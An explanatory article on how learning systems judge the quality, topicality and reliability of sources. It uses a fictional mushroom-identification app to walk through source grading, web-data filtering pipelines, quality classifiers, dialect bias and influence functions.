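# Judging the quality, topicality and reliability of information before a machine learns from it

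## What a system needs to know before it learns from a source

A machine-learning system gets its abilities from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. The examples come from web pages, social media, sensors, the output of other AI systems and labels entered by paid workers. Some of this material is wrong or out of date, and much of it is irrelevant to the task. A system that continues to learn after its release has to sort the material itself, often without human supervision. The *learner* is the system that may change its behaviour or stored knowledge in response to new information, and a *source* is whatever that information comes from.

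### A mushroom app and its four sources

The example here is a fictional app, with made-up figures, that classifies wild mushrooms as edible or poisonous from a photograph. Similar products exist, and people have come to harm using them. In July 2026 a family of three in Guizhou, in south-west China, cooked wild mushrooms that an AI tool had labelled "non-toxic", and all three fell ill, as 张 and 胡 report in *极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高* (2026). Yang (2026) reports in *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning* that French poison specialists suspect AI identification is behind a jump in cases in France too.

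Tests of mushroom identification apps give some idea of their error rates. In *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs*, Hodgson, McKenzie and colleagues (2023) ran three apps on photographs of 78 specimens that an expert had identified. Each app recognised between 30 and 44 percent of the poisonous ones. Another study tested 12 tools, and the best failed almost one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten, according to the news report *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*.

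Experts told 张 and 胡 that such a tool first picks a species by comparing the user's photograph with labelled ones, then looks up whether that species is poisonous. So the tool measures resemblance, and errors can occur at either step. Suppose the fictional app can improve both steps by learning from four sources.

An image site holds 10,000 mushroom photographs, each captioned by its uploader. Uploaders confuse species that look alike, and the photographs often don't show the features that distinguish them. A deadly *Amanita* has a ring on its stem and a cup at its base, while the edible white termite mushroom has no ring but has a long root running down to a termite nest. A photograph from above shows none of these features. The poisonous moonlight mushroom closely resembles the oyster mushroom but glows at night, which a daylight photograph doesn't show.

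Members of a mushroom hobby forum identify each other's finds. Some are very good at it and some are guessing, and many threads are about recipes or the weather. Folk tests circulate on forums like this, including the claims that poisonous mushrooms are brightly coloured or that they discolour garlic or silver. A mushroom researcher interviewed by 张 and 胡 dismissed all of these as unscientific.

Health authorities check what they publish, but their pages may still be years old or list only one country's species. Correct information may also be of little help to a system learning from it. 人民日报健康客户端 reported in *一家三口AI识菇中毒，4岁女童进PICU，专家：不采、不买、不吃野生蘑菇* (2026) that after a Wuhan family ate mushrooms an AI tool had failed to flag, the paediatrician Deng Youping advised people not to pick, buy or eat wild mushrooms at all. That is good advice for a family, but a photo classifier can't learn from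 it how two white mushrooms differ.

The last source is 200 other phones that run the same app and share the names they have given to their users' finds. They are *peer systems*, learning systems whose data or outputs the learner can use. Because they run the same software, they tend to make the same mistakes, so 200 matching answers may be no better evidence than one.

Even a careful source cannot easily label every fungus "edible" or "poisonous". Gizmodo, reporting on a consumer advocate's study, mentions 40 species that are poisonous raw but safe after cooking. One of the experts in the report by 张 and 胡 said that China has about 4,000 recorded species of large fungi, of which about 1,000 are edible and 400 to 600 are poisonous. Many of the others have not been recorded as either.

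### What learning from data means

A *classifier* is a program that sorts inputs into categories. The app's classifier converts a photograph into numbers, combines them with a large set of adjustable numbers called *weights*, and outputs a probability for each category. During training, engineers feed it photographs, each with a *label*, the answer attached to it. After each photograph or small batch, the training procedure adjusts the weights to move the output towards the label.

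Under the usual training objective, how strongly a training example changes a classifier's weights depends on the gap between the classifier's output and the label. Suppose a classifier with two categories, "poisonous" and "edible", gives a photograph of a death cap, a deadly mushroom, an 80 percent probability of "poisonous". If the label is "poisonous", the gap is 0.2 and the weights move slightly. If an uploader has mislabelled the picture "edible", the gap is 0.8 and the weights are pushed four times as hard in the wrong direction. Nothing in the procedure checks whether the label is correct, so that judgement has to come from somewhere else.

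The app also contains a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which answers users' questions. In *pretraining*, its developers adjusted its weights to predict each next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text. Sentences recommending the garlic test and sentences refuting it both count as text to predict, so if the web holds more copies of the recommendation, it will usually have more influence on the model. *Fine-tuning* comes later and uses much less text, such as a few thousand questions about mushrooms with approved answers. Each item has more influence than in pretraining, so a bad one can do more damage.

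A language model can also use information without changing its weights. The app fetches the health authority's page and places its text in the model's input beside the user's question. The model draws on the page for that answer, but the page doesn't affect the next user's answer unless the app saves it or a note about it. This difference affects how strict an assessment has to be, because engineers can easily delete a saved page but have no comparably simple way to remove one page's influence from the weights.

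### The requirement

Hanika, Herde and colleagues (2019), in *Collaborative Interactive Learning*, describe what systems must do to keep learning throughout their working life. Collaborative interactive learning is a research programme, begun in 2015, on autonomous systems that learn from one another and from people while participants come and go and tasks change. Such a system has to notice when it lacks knowledge, find out which source can supply it, and ask for it. It also has to assess its sources and the "quality, usefulness, topicality, etc." of the information it gathers.

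Hanika and colleagues list five kinds of source: the system's own sensors, other smart systems, humans, the internet (including social media), and simulations that can produce labelled data. The mushroom app already has a sensor (its camera), the internet and its peers, and it could also pay a human expert.

Kinds of source differ in cost as well as quality. Internet access is cheap and human time is expensive, so Hanika and colleagues would ask humans only in rare but important situations, and they expect the system to learn this trade-off too. If a mycologist (a scientist who studies fungi) charges €5 to identify a mushroom, checking all 10,000 captions on the image site would cost €50,000, and checking 200 would cost €1,000. A sensible system would use those 200 checks where a mistake could kill someone or where its other sources disagree.

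The paper sets out aims but does not define quality, usefulness or topicality, or give a procedure for measuring them. It also assumes that no expert is malicious or tries to deceive the learner, which does not hold on the open web. Even without deception the task is hard, because each of the four sources above can mislead the app when everyone behind it means well.

### Quality, topicality, reliability, credibility

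*Quality* is how good an item is as learning material. *Towards Automatic Veracity Assessment of Open Source Information* (García Lozano, Franke and colleagues, 2015) gives "fitness for use" as the most widely used definition, which implies that the same item can suit one task and not another, and that two users can judge it differently. The health authority's list is excellent material for the app's language model and close to worthless for its photo classifier. Machine-learning researchers usually need something they can compute, so they measure either how closely an item resembles text they already trust or whether the learner performs better after training on it. These two measures can disagree, so the word needs a stated meaning each time it is used.

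Information is *topical* if it is relevant to the learner's task and fresh, meaning still current. For a system learning to identify edible mushrooms, a forum thread on drying them is not relevant, and a list of edible species that predates the discovery of a toxin in one of them is not fresh.

A source's *reliability* is how often its statements on a given kind of question are right. The kind of question matters because a forum member may know the fungi of Bavaria thoroughly and those of Yunnan not at all. A statement's *credibility* is how likely it is to be true, given its source and everything else known.

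Intelligence services have graded the source separately from the statement since the Second World War, when British naval intelligence devised what people now call the Admiralty code. An officer gives the source a letter and the statement a numeral. Dragos, in *STANAG 2511*, reproduces the definitions from a NATO standard of January 2003, which are shortened below. A letter and a numeral on the same line are unrelated.

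| Source | Meaning | Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable, tried and trusted | 1 | Confirmed by a different source |
| B | Usually reliable, some doubt in a particular case | 2 | Probably true, though independence is uncertain |
| C | Fairly reliable, used occasionally | 3 | Possibly true, fits the known pattern |
| D | Not usually reliable, wrong more often than not | 4 | Doubtful, tends to conflict with the pattern |
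| E | Unreliable, unworthy of confidence | 5 | Improbable, contradicts earlier reports |
| F | No judgement possible, never used before | 6 | No judgement possible, nothing to compare it with |

The standard requires officers to grade the source and its report independently. A probably true report from a usually reliable source gets B2, and a report from the same source that nobody can compare with other information gets B6.

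A case from the mushroom app shows why it helps to grade a source separately from its statements. Say the health authority has been right in 98 of its last 100 statements about which species are safe, and it lists a certain species as edible. On that record alone, the odds that the statement is true are 49 to 1. A laboratory then finds amatoxin, a poison that destroys the liver, in a specimen. If such a finding is 500 times as likely for a poisonous species as for a harmless one, the odds drop to 49 to 500, and the statement's credibility to about 9 percent. Counting the statement as an error only lowers the authority's record from 98 in 100 to 98 in 101, so the authority is still an A source, though its statement is now grade 5.

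Suppose a forum member who has named the right species in only 30 of 100 earlier posts identifies a new find as a death cap. The odds that the name is right start at 3 to 7. A mycologist who has not seen the post then examines the spores and reaches the same name. If that agreement is 95 times as likely when the name is right as when it is wrong, the odds become 285 to 7, or about 98 percent. The member is still a poor source, right in 31 of 101 posts, but this post is a D1. A learner that kept a single trust score per source would accept the authority's mistake and discard a correct warning about a deadly mushroom.

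People find it hard to judge a source separately from its information. García Lozano and colleagues sent a questionnaire to intelligence staff at a Swedish military exercise and got 45 answers. Asked whether they would trust information graded A5 or E1, most chose A5, the contradicted report from the good source. Asked which was more probable, they split almost evenly between A5, E1 and "both the same". This is modest evidence, because the sample was small and "trust" is a loose word, but it fits what officers said in separate interviews, that information from a source graded A usually gets a 1, 2 or 3.

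Respondents to the same questionnaire disagreed about the more basic question of who the source is. When they had to choose the source in a newspaper article that quoted an eyewitness, their answers split equally between the newspaper, the journalist and the eyewitness. The app has to make the same choice with a photograph on the image site. The site, the uploader and the friend who told the uploader the name could each count as the source, and each would have a different record.

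### Why every assessment needs an anchor

Officers give a source the grade F when they have no past dealings with it, and give a report the grade 6 when they have no earlier information to compare it with. A learner that meets a new website is in the same position. Reading the page more closely will not help much, since a false caption can be as fluent and confident as a true one. The learner needs an outside point of comparison, or *anchor*.

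A *reference set* is a small body of data that the learner's builders trust enough to test other data against. For the app, it might be the 200 photographs whose specimens the mycologist examined. If the captions agree with the mycologist on 164 of them, and the 200 are a random sample, then about 82 percent of the site's captions are right, give or take five points. That figure is an average for the whole site, so it doesn't show which of the other 9,800 captions are wrong. The mycologist can also make mistakes, and the set is little help in judging captions for species it doesn't include.

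Checking whether sources agree takes less work, but agreement is only useful evidence if the sources are independent. Suppose two forum members are each right 80 percent of the time about whether a find is edible or poisonous, and both kinds are equally common. If they judge separately and agree, the chance that they are right rises to 94 percent. If one has copied the other, it stays at 80 percent. One respondent in the Swedish study said they "usually don't verify independence". The 200 phones would immediately fail such a check.

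Later outcomes are the most direct test of a claim, but they take time to appear and can mislead. Deng Youping told 人民日报健康客户端 that amatoxin poisoning usually starts 6 to 12 hours after the meal with vomiting and diarrhoea, which may then clear up for a day or two while the toxin attacks the liver. An app that asked users the next morning whether they felt well could record a lethal mushroom species as safe.

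Any of these anchors can be questioned, and a learner cannot check everything against them. In *Evaluating Information Found in Journal Articles*, Diller (2000) made this point about people and about the androids he hoped would one day learn as people do, because testing one statement means taking many untested ones for granted. He proposed believing by default, then thoroughly checking the few beliefs that matter most. Easily recognised warning signs, such as an author's agenda or a clash with what the reader already knows, can override the default. The default looks too generous where a wrong belief can be fatal, but Diller counts serious consequences among the reasons to hold back. After assessing an item, the learner can accept it, reject it or flag it for later, as Diller's reader does. It can also give the item less weight, correct it or ask a person.

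## Quality as resemblance to text already trusted

The mushroom app's builders can check 200 captions against the mycologist's verdicts. Developers who pretrain a language model have billions of web pages and no expert for each subject, so they train a small program, called a *quality classifier*, on examples of text they already trust. They use it to score every page by how similar it looks to the examples, then train the language model on the pages with high scores. Quality here means resemblance to the examples. Developers mostly use the other measure, the effect on the learner, to check the classifier.

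### Turning a crawl into candidate text

Most pipelines begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots that has been growing since 2007. Two projects documented their pipelines in unusual detail. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for training data, DCLM for short, and a dataset built for it. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) introduced FineWeb and a smaller selection from it, FineWeb-Edu. Both teams judged most steps by training small, otherwise identical models on different versions of the data.

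Suppose the app's builders want web text for its language model, and the crawl includes the hobby forum. A crawled forum page is HTML with menus and adverts around a dozen replies, so the builders first run an extractor that tries to keep only the replies. Common Crawl also offers ready-made text files, but these retain much of the clutter. Li and colleagues compared models trained on text extracted in different ways, using their Core score, an average over 22 language tests on which 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect. Models trained on the ready-made files scored 20.7, while those trained on the output of two better extractors scored 24.1 and 24.5.

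A small classifier then predicts each page's language. Penedo and colleagues kept pages that scored at least 0.65 for English. A thread full of Latin species names might score lower.

The next step is to remove duplicates. A program can find exact copies easily by computing a short fingerprint of each page and comparing fingerprints. In *CuraWeb* (2026), removing exact copies alone cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. To find near-copies, Penedo and colleagues used MinHash, which breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 numbers from them. The probability that two pages agree on any one number equals the share of runs they have in common. The numbers form 14 groups of eight, and two pages count as duplicates if they match on all eight numbers in any group. Pages that share 75 percent of their runs have a 77 percent chance of being caught, and pages that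 share half have a 5 percent chance.

For the app, this means 300 near-copies of a page recommending the garlic test shrink to roughly one, so the claim loses the weight it gained from repetition. Pages that make the same claim in different words all survive. The procedure also doesn't distinguish true pages from false ones, and it keeps one page from each cluster at random.

Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots at once, working back from the newest. In a snapshot from 2013, this left only the tenth of the text that no later snapshot repeated. Models trained on that tenth did worse than models trained on the text the procedure had removed, and the researchers found more adverts and lists of keywords in the tenth that was kept. Pages that stay online for years seem to be better on average than pages that vanish. The researchers switched to removing duplicates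 within each snapshot.

Hand-written rules then remove pages by their form. Penedo and colleagues computed more than 50 statistics on the better and the worse text from that 2013 snapshot, looked for those that differed between the two, and kept three new rules after testing. The rules remove a page if at most 12 percent of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10 percent of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67 percent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together they removed about 22 percent of the text and raised the average test score by about 1 percent. They would also remove a forum thread in which five experienced members each identified a mushroom as a death cap in the same few unpunctuated words.

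Common filtering rules often drop pages worth keeping. In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a large language model label 5,000 pages as worth keeping or not. The model judged 31 to 65 percent of the dropped pages worth keeping, depending on the rule. The AI developer Reflection found in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that a standard set of rules would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the mathematics, code and science text that it had selected from the web. Pages full of formulas and code break rules written for ordinary prose.

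### Two quality classifiers

Li and colleagues trained their classifier on about 400,000 documents. Half were positive examples, and half were a random sample of crawled pages that had passed the earlier steps. The classifier uses fastText, a simple and very fast method that represents a document's words and word pairs as lists of numbers, called *embeddings*, averages them, and learns which averages go with the positive examples. Li and colleagues then scored the crawl with the classifier and kept the top 10 percent.

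The choice of positive examples had a large effect. Li and colleagues tried Wikipedia alone and a mixture, similar to the one used for GPT-3, of Wikipedia, books and popular web pages. They got the best results with OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of AI-generated instructions and answers, combined with popular posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Models with about 7 billion weights reached a Core score of 41.0 with this set, 37.5 with the mixture and 35.7 with Wikipedia alone. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that the text these developers trusted consists mostly of questions and answers, with little encyclopedic prose. Li and colleagues also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use in finding good training text.

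FineWeb-Edu selects web pages that resemble ones a language model rated highly, rather than ones from an already trusted set. Penedo and colleagues asked the model, Llama 3, to rate 460,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5, with a prompt that stressed grade-school and middle-school knowledge. They then trained a much smaller model on 410,000 of the ratings to predict a page's rating from its embedding, and kept every page with a rounded predicted score of 3 or more. This reduced 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1.3 trillion.

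These two classifiers often disagree. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) ran both on one snapshot and listed the 1,000 web domains that supplied the most high-scoring pages for each. Only 368 domains were on both lists. Reflection tested both on a small set of pages its staff had hand-picked as clearly good or clearly bad, including difficult cases such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. The DCLM classifier ranked a good page above a bad one 65 percent of the time and the FineWeb-Edu classifier 52 percent, where chance would give 50. The set was deliberately hard, so these figures understate how well the classifiers do on ordinary pages.

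### Pipelines in 2026

Reflection's pipeline has the same steps, arranged differently. It started from 245 billion pages, removed exact copies to leave 97 billion, and separated mathematics, code and science from the rest so that each could have its own rules. For general English text, removing near-duplicates cut 100.8 trillion tokens to 47.0 trillion, the rules cut that to 14.9 trillion, and a quality classifier cut it to 6.7 trillion. Reflection trained this classifier on several hundred thousand pages that a strong language model had labelled as worth keeping or not. With the same sampling schedule, a model trained on pages sorted by the DCLM classifier would need about 1.35 times as much computation to predict general web text as well as one trained on pages sorted by Reflection's classifier.

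Several developers have also replaced the single cutoff with multiple tiers. Reflection divided its English text into 20 tiers by score, dropped the lowest 11 and repeated the higher tiers more often. *Olmo 3* (2025) sorted pages into 24 topics and then into 20 tiers within each topic, so that a page on cooking was ranked against other pages on cooking.

Others edit pages instead of dropping them. In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) delete single bad lines where older pipelines delete the whole page, and accept a page if either of two classifiers passes it. They got 50 billion usable tokens from a snapshot that yielded 40 billion under DCLM's method. Yu and colleagues replaced both the extractor and the rules with one language model of 0.6 billion weights, which keeps, edits, deletes or rewrites each page. Models trained on its output had Core scores 3.8 to 4.7 percent higher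 than those trained with the best alternative. By contrast, according to the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers cleaned most of their text with rules and used classifiers sparingly, to avoid bias from the classifying model.

### Why the score is a ratio

A classifier trained to separate a trusted set from a crawl ranks pages by how common their kind is in the trusted set relative to the crawl, not by how typical they are of the trusted set. Let T be how common a kind of page is in the trusted set, and C how common it is in the crawl. If developers train on equal numbers of pages from each, the share of training pages of that kind that come from the trusted set is T / (T + C), and a classifier that makes as few errors as possible learns to output this share. Dividing the top and bottom by C gives r / (r + 1), where r = T / C. This rises with r, so sorting pages by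 score is the same as sorting them by r.

Suppose document X is a general paragraph about mushrooms as food. Pages like it make up 4 in every million of the trusted set and 8 in every million of the crawl. Document Y explains how to tell a death cap from its edible lookalikes, and pages like it make up 2 in every million of the trusted set and 1 in every million of the crawl. X scores 4/(4 + 8), or 0.33, and Y scores 2/(2 + 1), or 0.67. Y scores higher even though pages like X are twice as common in the trusted set, because pages like X are eight times as common in the crawl. If the developers had trained on nine crawled pages for every trusted one, X would have scored 0.05 and Y 0.18, so Y would still have ranked higher.

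Real classifiers only approximate this, and the formula does not describe FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which learned to copy ratings. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) conclude that where the formula holds, a high score means "like the trusted set and unlike the crawl". To copy the trusted set, one would instead use *importance sampling*, which picks pages in the trusted set's proportions and so would pick pages like X twice as often as pages like Y, whereas a filter with a cut at 0.5 drops X altogether.

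### Does filtered text resemble the trusted set?

Nait Saada and colleagues tested this with models of 350 million weights. They scored RedPajama-V2, a web collection of 32 trillion tokens, against each of several trusted sets, kept top-scoring fractions of different sizes, and trained a model on each selection. They then measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, and its *loss* on the trusted set, meaning how badly it predicted the next token there.

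Accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter, apart from a dip at the strict end when the trusted set was a collection of mathematical web pages. Loss on the trusted set fell and then rose for every trusted set except ARC-Easy itself. With two of the sets, OpenOrca (questions and instructions with AI-written answers) and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the trusted set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl. So the models with the best test scores were generally not the ones that best predicted the text that was supposed to define quality.

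To find out why, the researchers divided KnowledgePile into ten parts by the classifier's score. As the filter became stricter, the models predicted the top tenth better and better, but did much worse on the bottom tenth, which most resembles the crawl, like document X. A strict filter in effect discards the part of the trusted set that looks like ordinary web text and selects text resembling the rest, which is closer to the test questions. Importance sampling against OpenOrca had the opposite effect, improving prediction of OpenOrca but lowering accuracy on ARC-Easy.

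The paper's most surprising claim is that filtered data can beat the trusted set itself, even when there is enough trusted text to train on. The model trained on the trusted set reached 50.1 percent accuracy, and the model trained on filtered data reached 53.8 percent. But the trusted set was also filtered from the crawl, rather than collected from books or articles. Nait Saada and colleagues filtered the crawl against OpenOrca and kept the top 20 percent as the trusted set. They then used this selection as the standard for a second filtering and kept the top 1 percent. The experiment therefore compares one loose filter with two successive filters, the second very strict, and earlier results in the same paper suggest that the stricter selection would do better.

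Li and colleagues provide better evidence for the claim. They replaced a third of their training text with Wikipedia, books, research papers, Stack Exchange answers and code. When the web text was poorly filtered, this improved results, raising the Core score from 23.7 to 25.9 for C4, an older dataset cleaned only by rules. When the web text was their own filtered selection, the score fell from 31.1 to 29.9. They tested only one mixing ratio in this experiment, so a smaller share of trusted text might have done no harm.

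Nait Saada and colleagues then tested whether the classifier's score measures quality in any general sense, using a criterion they call *data-conditioning*. Dataset A is better conditioned than dataset B if a model trained on A predicts B better than a model trained on B itself, given the same amount of training. This can happen because training is imperfect and clean text can be easier to learn from. As a check, they made text worse in a controlled way by shuffling the tokens in a growing share of documents. Models trained on less shuffled collections mostly did better on the more shuffled ones too, and the only exception was training on unshuffled text. Collections graded by the quality classifier showed no such pattern.

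The researchers conclude that the classifier measures something closer to similarity of style or subject. That seems right, though the test is demanding. A model trained only on field guides would predict forum chatter badly because it had never seen any, but that would not make field guides bad training text for the mushroom app. The failure shows that the scores do not rank text from clean to garbled.

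### Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia

If the score depends on style, changing only the style should change the score. To test this, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of a Wikipedia article, with instructions to change only the presentation and not the information. They scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar classifiers from the Nemotron-CC project, all on the scale from 0 to 5.

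| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Share of pages lifted to 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column shows the share of pages that a filter with a threshold of 3 would have rejected before the rewriting and accepted after it. The paper's abstract gives about 7 percent for FineWeb-Edu, but its detailed results assign that figure to the Mixtral classifier and 6 percent to FineWeb-Edu. The 6 percent figure is probably correct, and it is large when the filter normally passes about a tenth of the text. Mean scores rose in all 26 subject areas examined.

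Some of the rise may be deserved, since a rewritten page can be better organised and free of leftover menu text, and the language model may have changed some of the content despite its instructions. The classifiers also accept no more than 512 tokens, so moving the substance of a long page to the top could raise its score. Still, a page that says the same thing as before should not become much more educational. The finding also matters for pipelines that rewrite text before scoring its resemblance to trusted text, because rewriting changes the feature that the score measures. People could also rewrite bad text deliberately to get it past a filter.

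Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also traced the problem to the ratings from which such classifiers learn. Three master's students rated the same 100 pages by FineWeb-Edu's criteria, and their ratings averaged 0.77 points below those of a Llama model. That is a large gap on a six-point scale, and it would change whether many pages pass a threshold of 3. The gap may be different for web pages in general, because the researchers chose pages on which the classifier's scores for the original and rewritten versions differed most.

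### A true post and a false article

A text can resemble trusted writing and still be wrong, as two invented examples show. A forum member answers a question about a photograph: "dont eat it, ring on the stem + cup at the base = death cap. garlic proves nothing." An online encyclopedia of folk customs has this entry: "The garlic test is a traditional method for establishing the edibility of wild fungi. A clove that retains its colour during cooking indicates a safe species." The entry reads more like a trusted reference work, but its advice could kill a reader whom the forum post could save.

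Suppose writing like the post is ten times as common in the crawl as in the trusted set, and writing like the entry is twice as common in the trusted set as in the crawl. The post scores 0.09 and the entry 0.67, and a filter keeps only the entry. Changing "indicates" to "does not indicate" makes the entry true but leaves nearly all its words the same, so a classifier that averages over words will give it almost the same score. A trusted set made of true statements does not help much, because the classifier learns how those statements are worded, and false ones can use the same wording.

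A large language model that rates pages can do better, since it may have learned that the garlic test is useless. Some prompts list accuracy as a criterion, including the one behind the quality classifier in *Gaperon* (2025), a project on French and English models, and the one that *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) gives to AI agents that look for faults in training text. FineWeb-Edu's rater judged educational value. Some pipelines then train a small classifier to copy the ratings, and if it works from a page's general wording, it has little basis for reproducing the larger model's judgment about garlic. The app's builders would need to check claims about edibility by other means.

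### Whose text the filters remove

The same dependence on style affects whole groups of writers. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak. They ran 16 automatic filters, including language, toxicity and quality filters, on equal numbers of web texts that a dialect classifier had identified as African American Language and as White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the African American Language texts. The researchers also found that such texts made up 0.03 percent of documents in a sample of the finished dataset FineWeb and 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu.

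These figures rest on the dialect classifier, which is unreliable on web pages. When native speakers checked texts from the C4 dataset that the classifier had labelled as African American Language with a probability above 0.9, they found features of the dialect in only 23 percent. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and artists' names. A filter should remove such lists, so their presence in the group labelled as African American Language may explain part of the gap between the two groups. Penedo and colleagues provide some separate support, since a model trained on plain FineWeb was better at predicting a collection of African American English tweets than a model trained on FineWeb-Edu. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, cite two studies in which filtering out toxic text also marginalised dialects, as well as mentions of minority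 identities.

Two of the three filters that did not disfavour African American Language used Wikipedia as trusted text, even though Wikipedia contains hardly any of that dialect. This may be because a filter's scores depend on the crawl as well as on the trusted text, so using trusted text in standard English does not by itself determine how the filter will score a dialect.

Quality filters built for English can misjudge text in other languages. *Fanar* (2025), which describes an Arabic-centred AI system, shows a high-quality Arabic article that failed one of the C4 rules. Classifiers can also score non-English text too high. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), a study of scoring whole websites, the DCLM classifier gave non-English sites scores of about 0.37 and English ones about 0.04. The FineWeb-Edu classifier scored the two groups alike, so the non-English sites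 are unlikely to have been nine times better. Li and colleagues had trained the DCLM classifier on English pages, and a word that is very rare in both halves of the training data can get a high or low ratio by chance. Developers can fix some of these errors by adapting a classifier to more languages. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), an adapted version of the FineWeb-Edu classifier gave consistent scores across many languages, and its ratings carried over to languages outside its training.

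### Higher benchmark scores

Defenders of quality filters can answer that filtered text trains better models, whatever the score measures, and the evidence for this is good. In Li and colleagues' comparison of filters, the DCLM classifier raised the Core score from 27.5 to 30.2. Compared with FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy from 33 to 37 percent on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and from 46 to 57 percent on the ARC science questions. Gowtham and colleagues found that the classifier step, applied after extraction, rules and the removal of duplicates, added nearly 3 points to an average score of 45.45.

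Part of such a gain could come from leaked test questions. The Gaperon team hid benchmark questions in a large collection of documents and checked how four classifiers ranked them. The DCLM classifier put them very near the top, which is unsurprising because it learned from questions and answers. If every leaked question ranked in the top 5 percent, keeping only that slice would make the questions 20 times as common in the training text. Li and colleagues checked for this by deleting the overlaps they could find with MMLU and with HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and retraining. Accuracy went from 51.8 to 52.7 percent on MMLU and from 77.9 to 78.4 percent on HellaSwag, so leaks did not explain the gains on those two tests.

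Resemblance to the tests is harder to rule out, because some developers aim for it. One of the two classifiers in FLUX learned from pages whose embeddings were close to examples from the training portions of nine benchmarks, and the score came from those same benchmarks. This is reasonable if the benchmarks represent what users need, but it makes a high score weaker evidence that the text is good for anything else. The advantage of filtering may also shrink as training computation increases. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), the unfiltered crawl eventually overtook every filtered version. Filtering by quality does not always help with other kinds of data either. For *FineVision* (2025), a collection of images with text, a model rated the examples on four quality scales, and dropping the low-rated ones generally did not improve the models trained on the collection.

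Benchmark scores do not answer the complaint about dialects and communities. Deas and colleagues point out that the tests draw on sources such as academic exams and video captions, which are unlikely to contain African American Language, so a filter could remove all text in that dialect without lowering any score. The FineVision paper cites a study of image-text data in which restricting the data to English raised scores on benchmarks centred on Western countries but worsened the model's cultural understanding and its performance for underrepresented socioeconomic groups.

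## Quality as effect on the learner

Under the rival definition, data are good if learning from them makes the learner better at its intended task, regardless of what the items look like.

Quality then depends on what the learner already knows, as well as on its task. A clear picture of a fly agaric is very useful to a classifier that has never seen one and almost useless to one that has seen 5,000. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, define the value of a change to the training data as the resulting change in a chosen score, given the model's present weights, the mixture of data it is training on and the remaining training budget. The value can change when any of these does. Material that helped a model early on may be redundant later, and some material becomes useful only after the model has learned something else, so the examples that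 influenced the model most in the past need not be the best ones to train on next. Matlin and colleagues also cite experiments on web text in which selecting pages for their similarity to a reference corpus did no better than selecting at random.

The direct way to measure an item's effect is to train the learner twice, with and without the item, and compare the test results. Researchers do this for whole datasets, as in the data-conditioning test of Nait Saada and colleagues. Testing each of the 10,000 photographs on the image site this way would take 10,000 extra training runs, and chance differences between runs could easily hide the effect of one photograph, so researchers estimate the effect instead.

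### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how the loss on a test example would change if one training example counted for slightly more in training. Koh and Liang adapted the idea from statistics to deep learning in 2017. It uses *gradients*. A gradient is a list with one number per weight, showing how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. For a training example z and a test example t:

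influence of z on t = −g(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

g(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example z, and g(t) is the gradient of the loss on the test example t, both taken at the end of training. H, the *Hessian*, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights move, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The ᵀ means multiplying the lists g(t) and H⁻¹g(z) entry by entry and adding up the products. The formula can be read from right to left. Giving z more importance pushes the weights in the direction opposite to g(z). Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts this push into a movement, which is long where the loss is flat and short where it curves sharply. Multiplying by g(t) then converts the movement into a change in test loss. A negative result means that z helps to lower the test loss.

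Suppose the classifier has a single weight and H is 4. g(z) is −2 for a correctly labelled training photograph of a death cap, and g(t) is −1 for a test photograph of another death cap. The influence is −(−1) × ¼ × (−2), or −0.5, so raising the training photograph's importance by 0.01 lowers the test loss by 0.005. If the uploader had captioned it "edible", g(z) might be +2, and the same change would raise the test loss by 0.005. Removing an example from a training set of 1,000 amounts to lowering its importance by 0.001, so removing the correctly labelled photograph would raise the test loss by about 0.0005.

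For a model with 7 billion weights, H has 49 quintillion entries. Nobody can compute its inverse, so every practical method uses an approximation. The approximation that needs the least computation leaves H out and compares the gradients directly. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of neural networks. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, the score for a neural network is better interpreted as the model's response to giving an example extra importance than as a prediction of the result of retraining without it.

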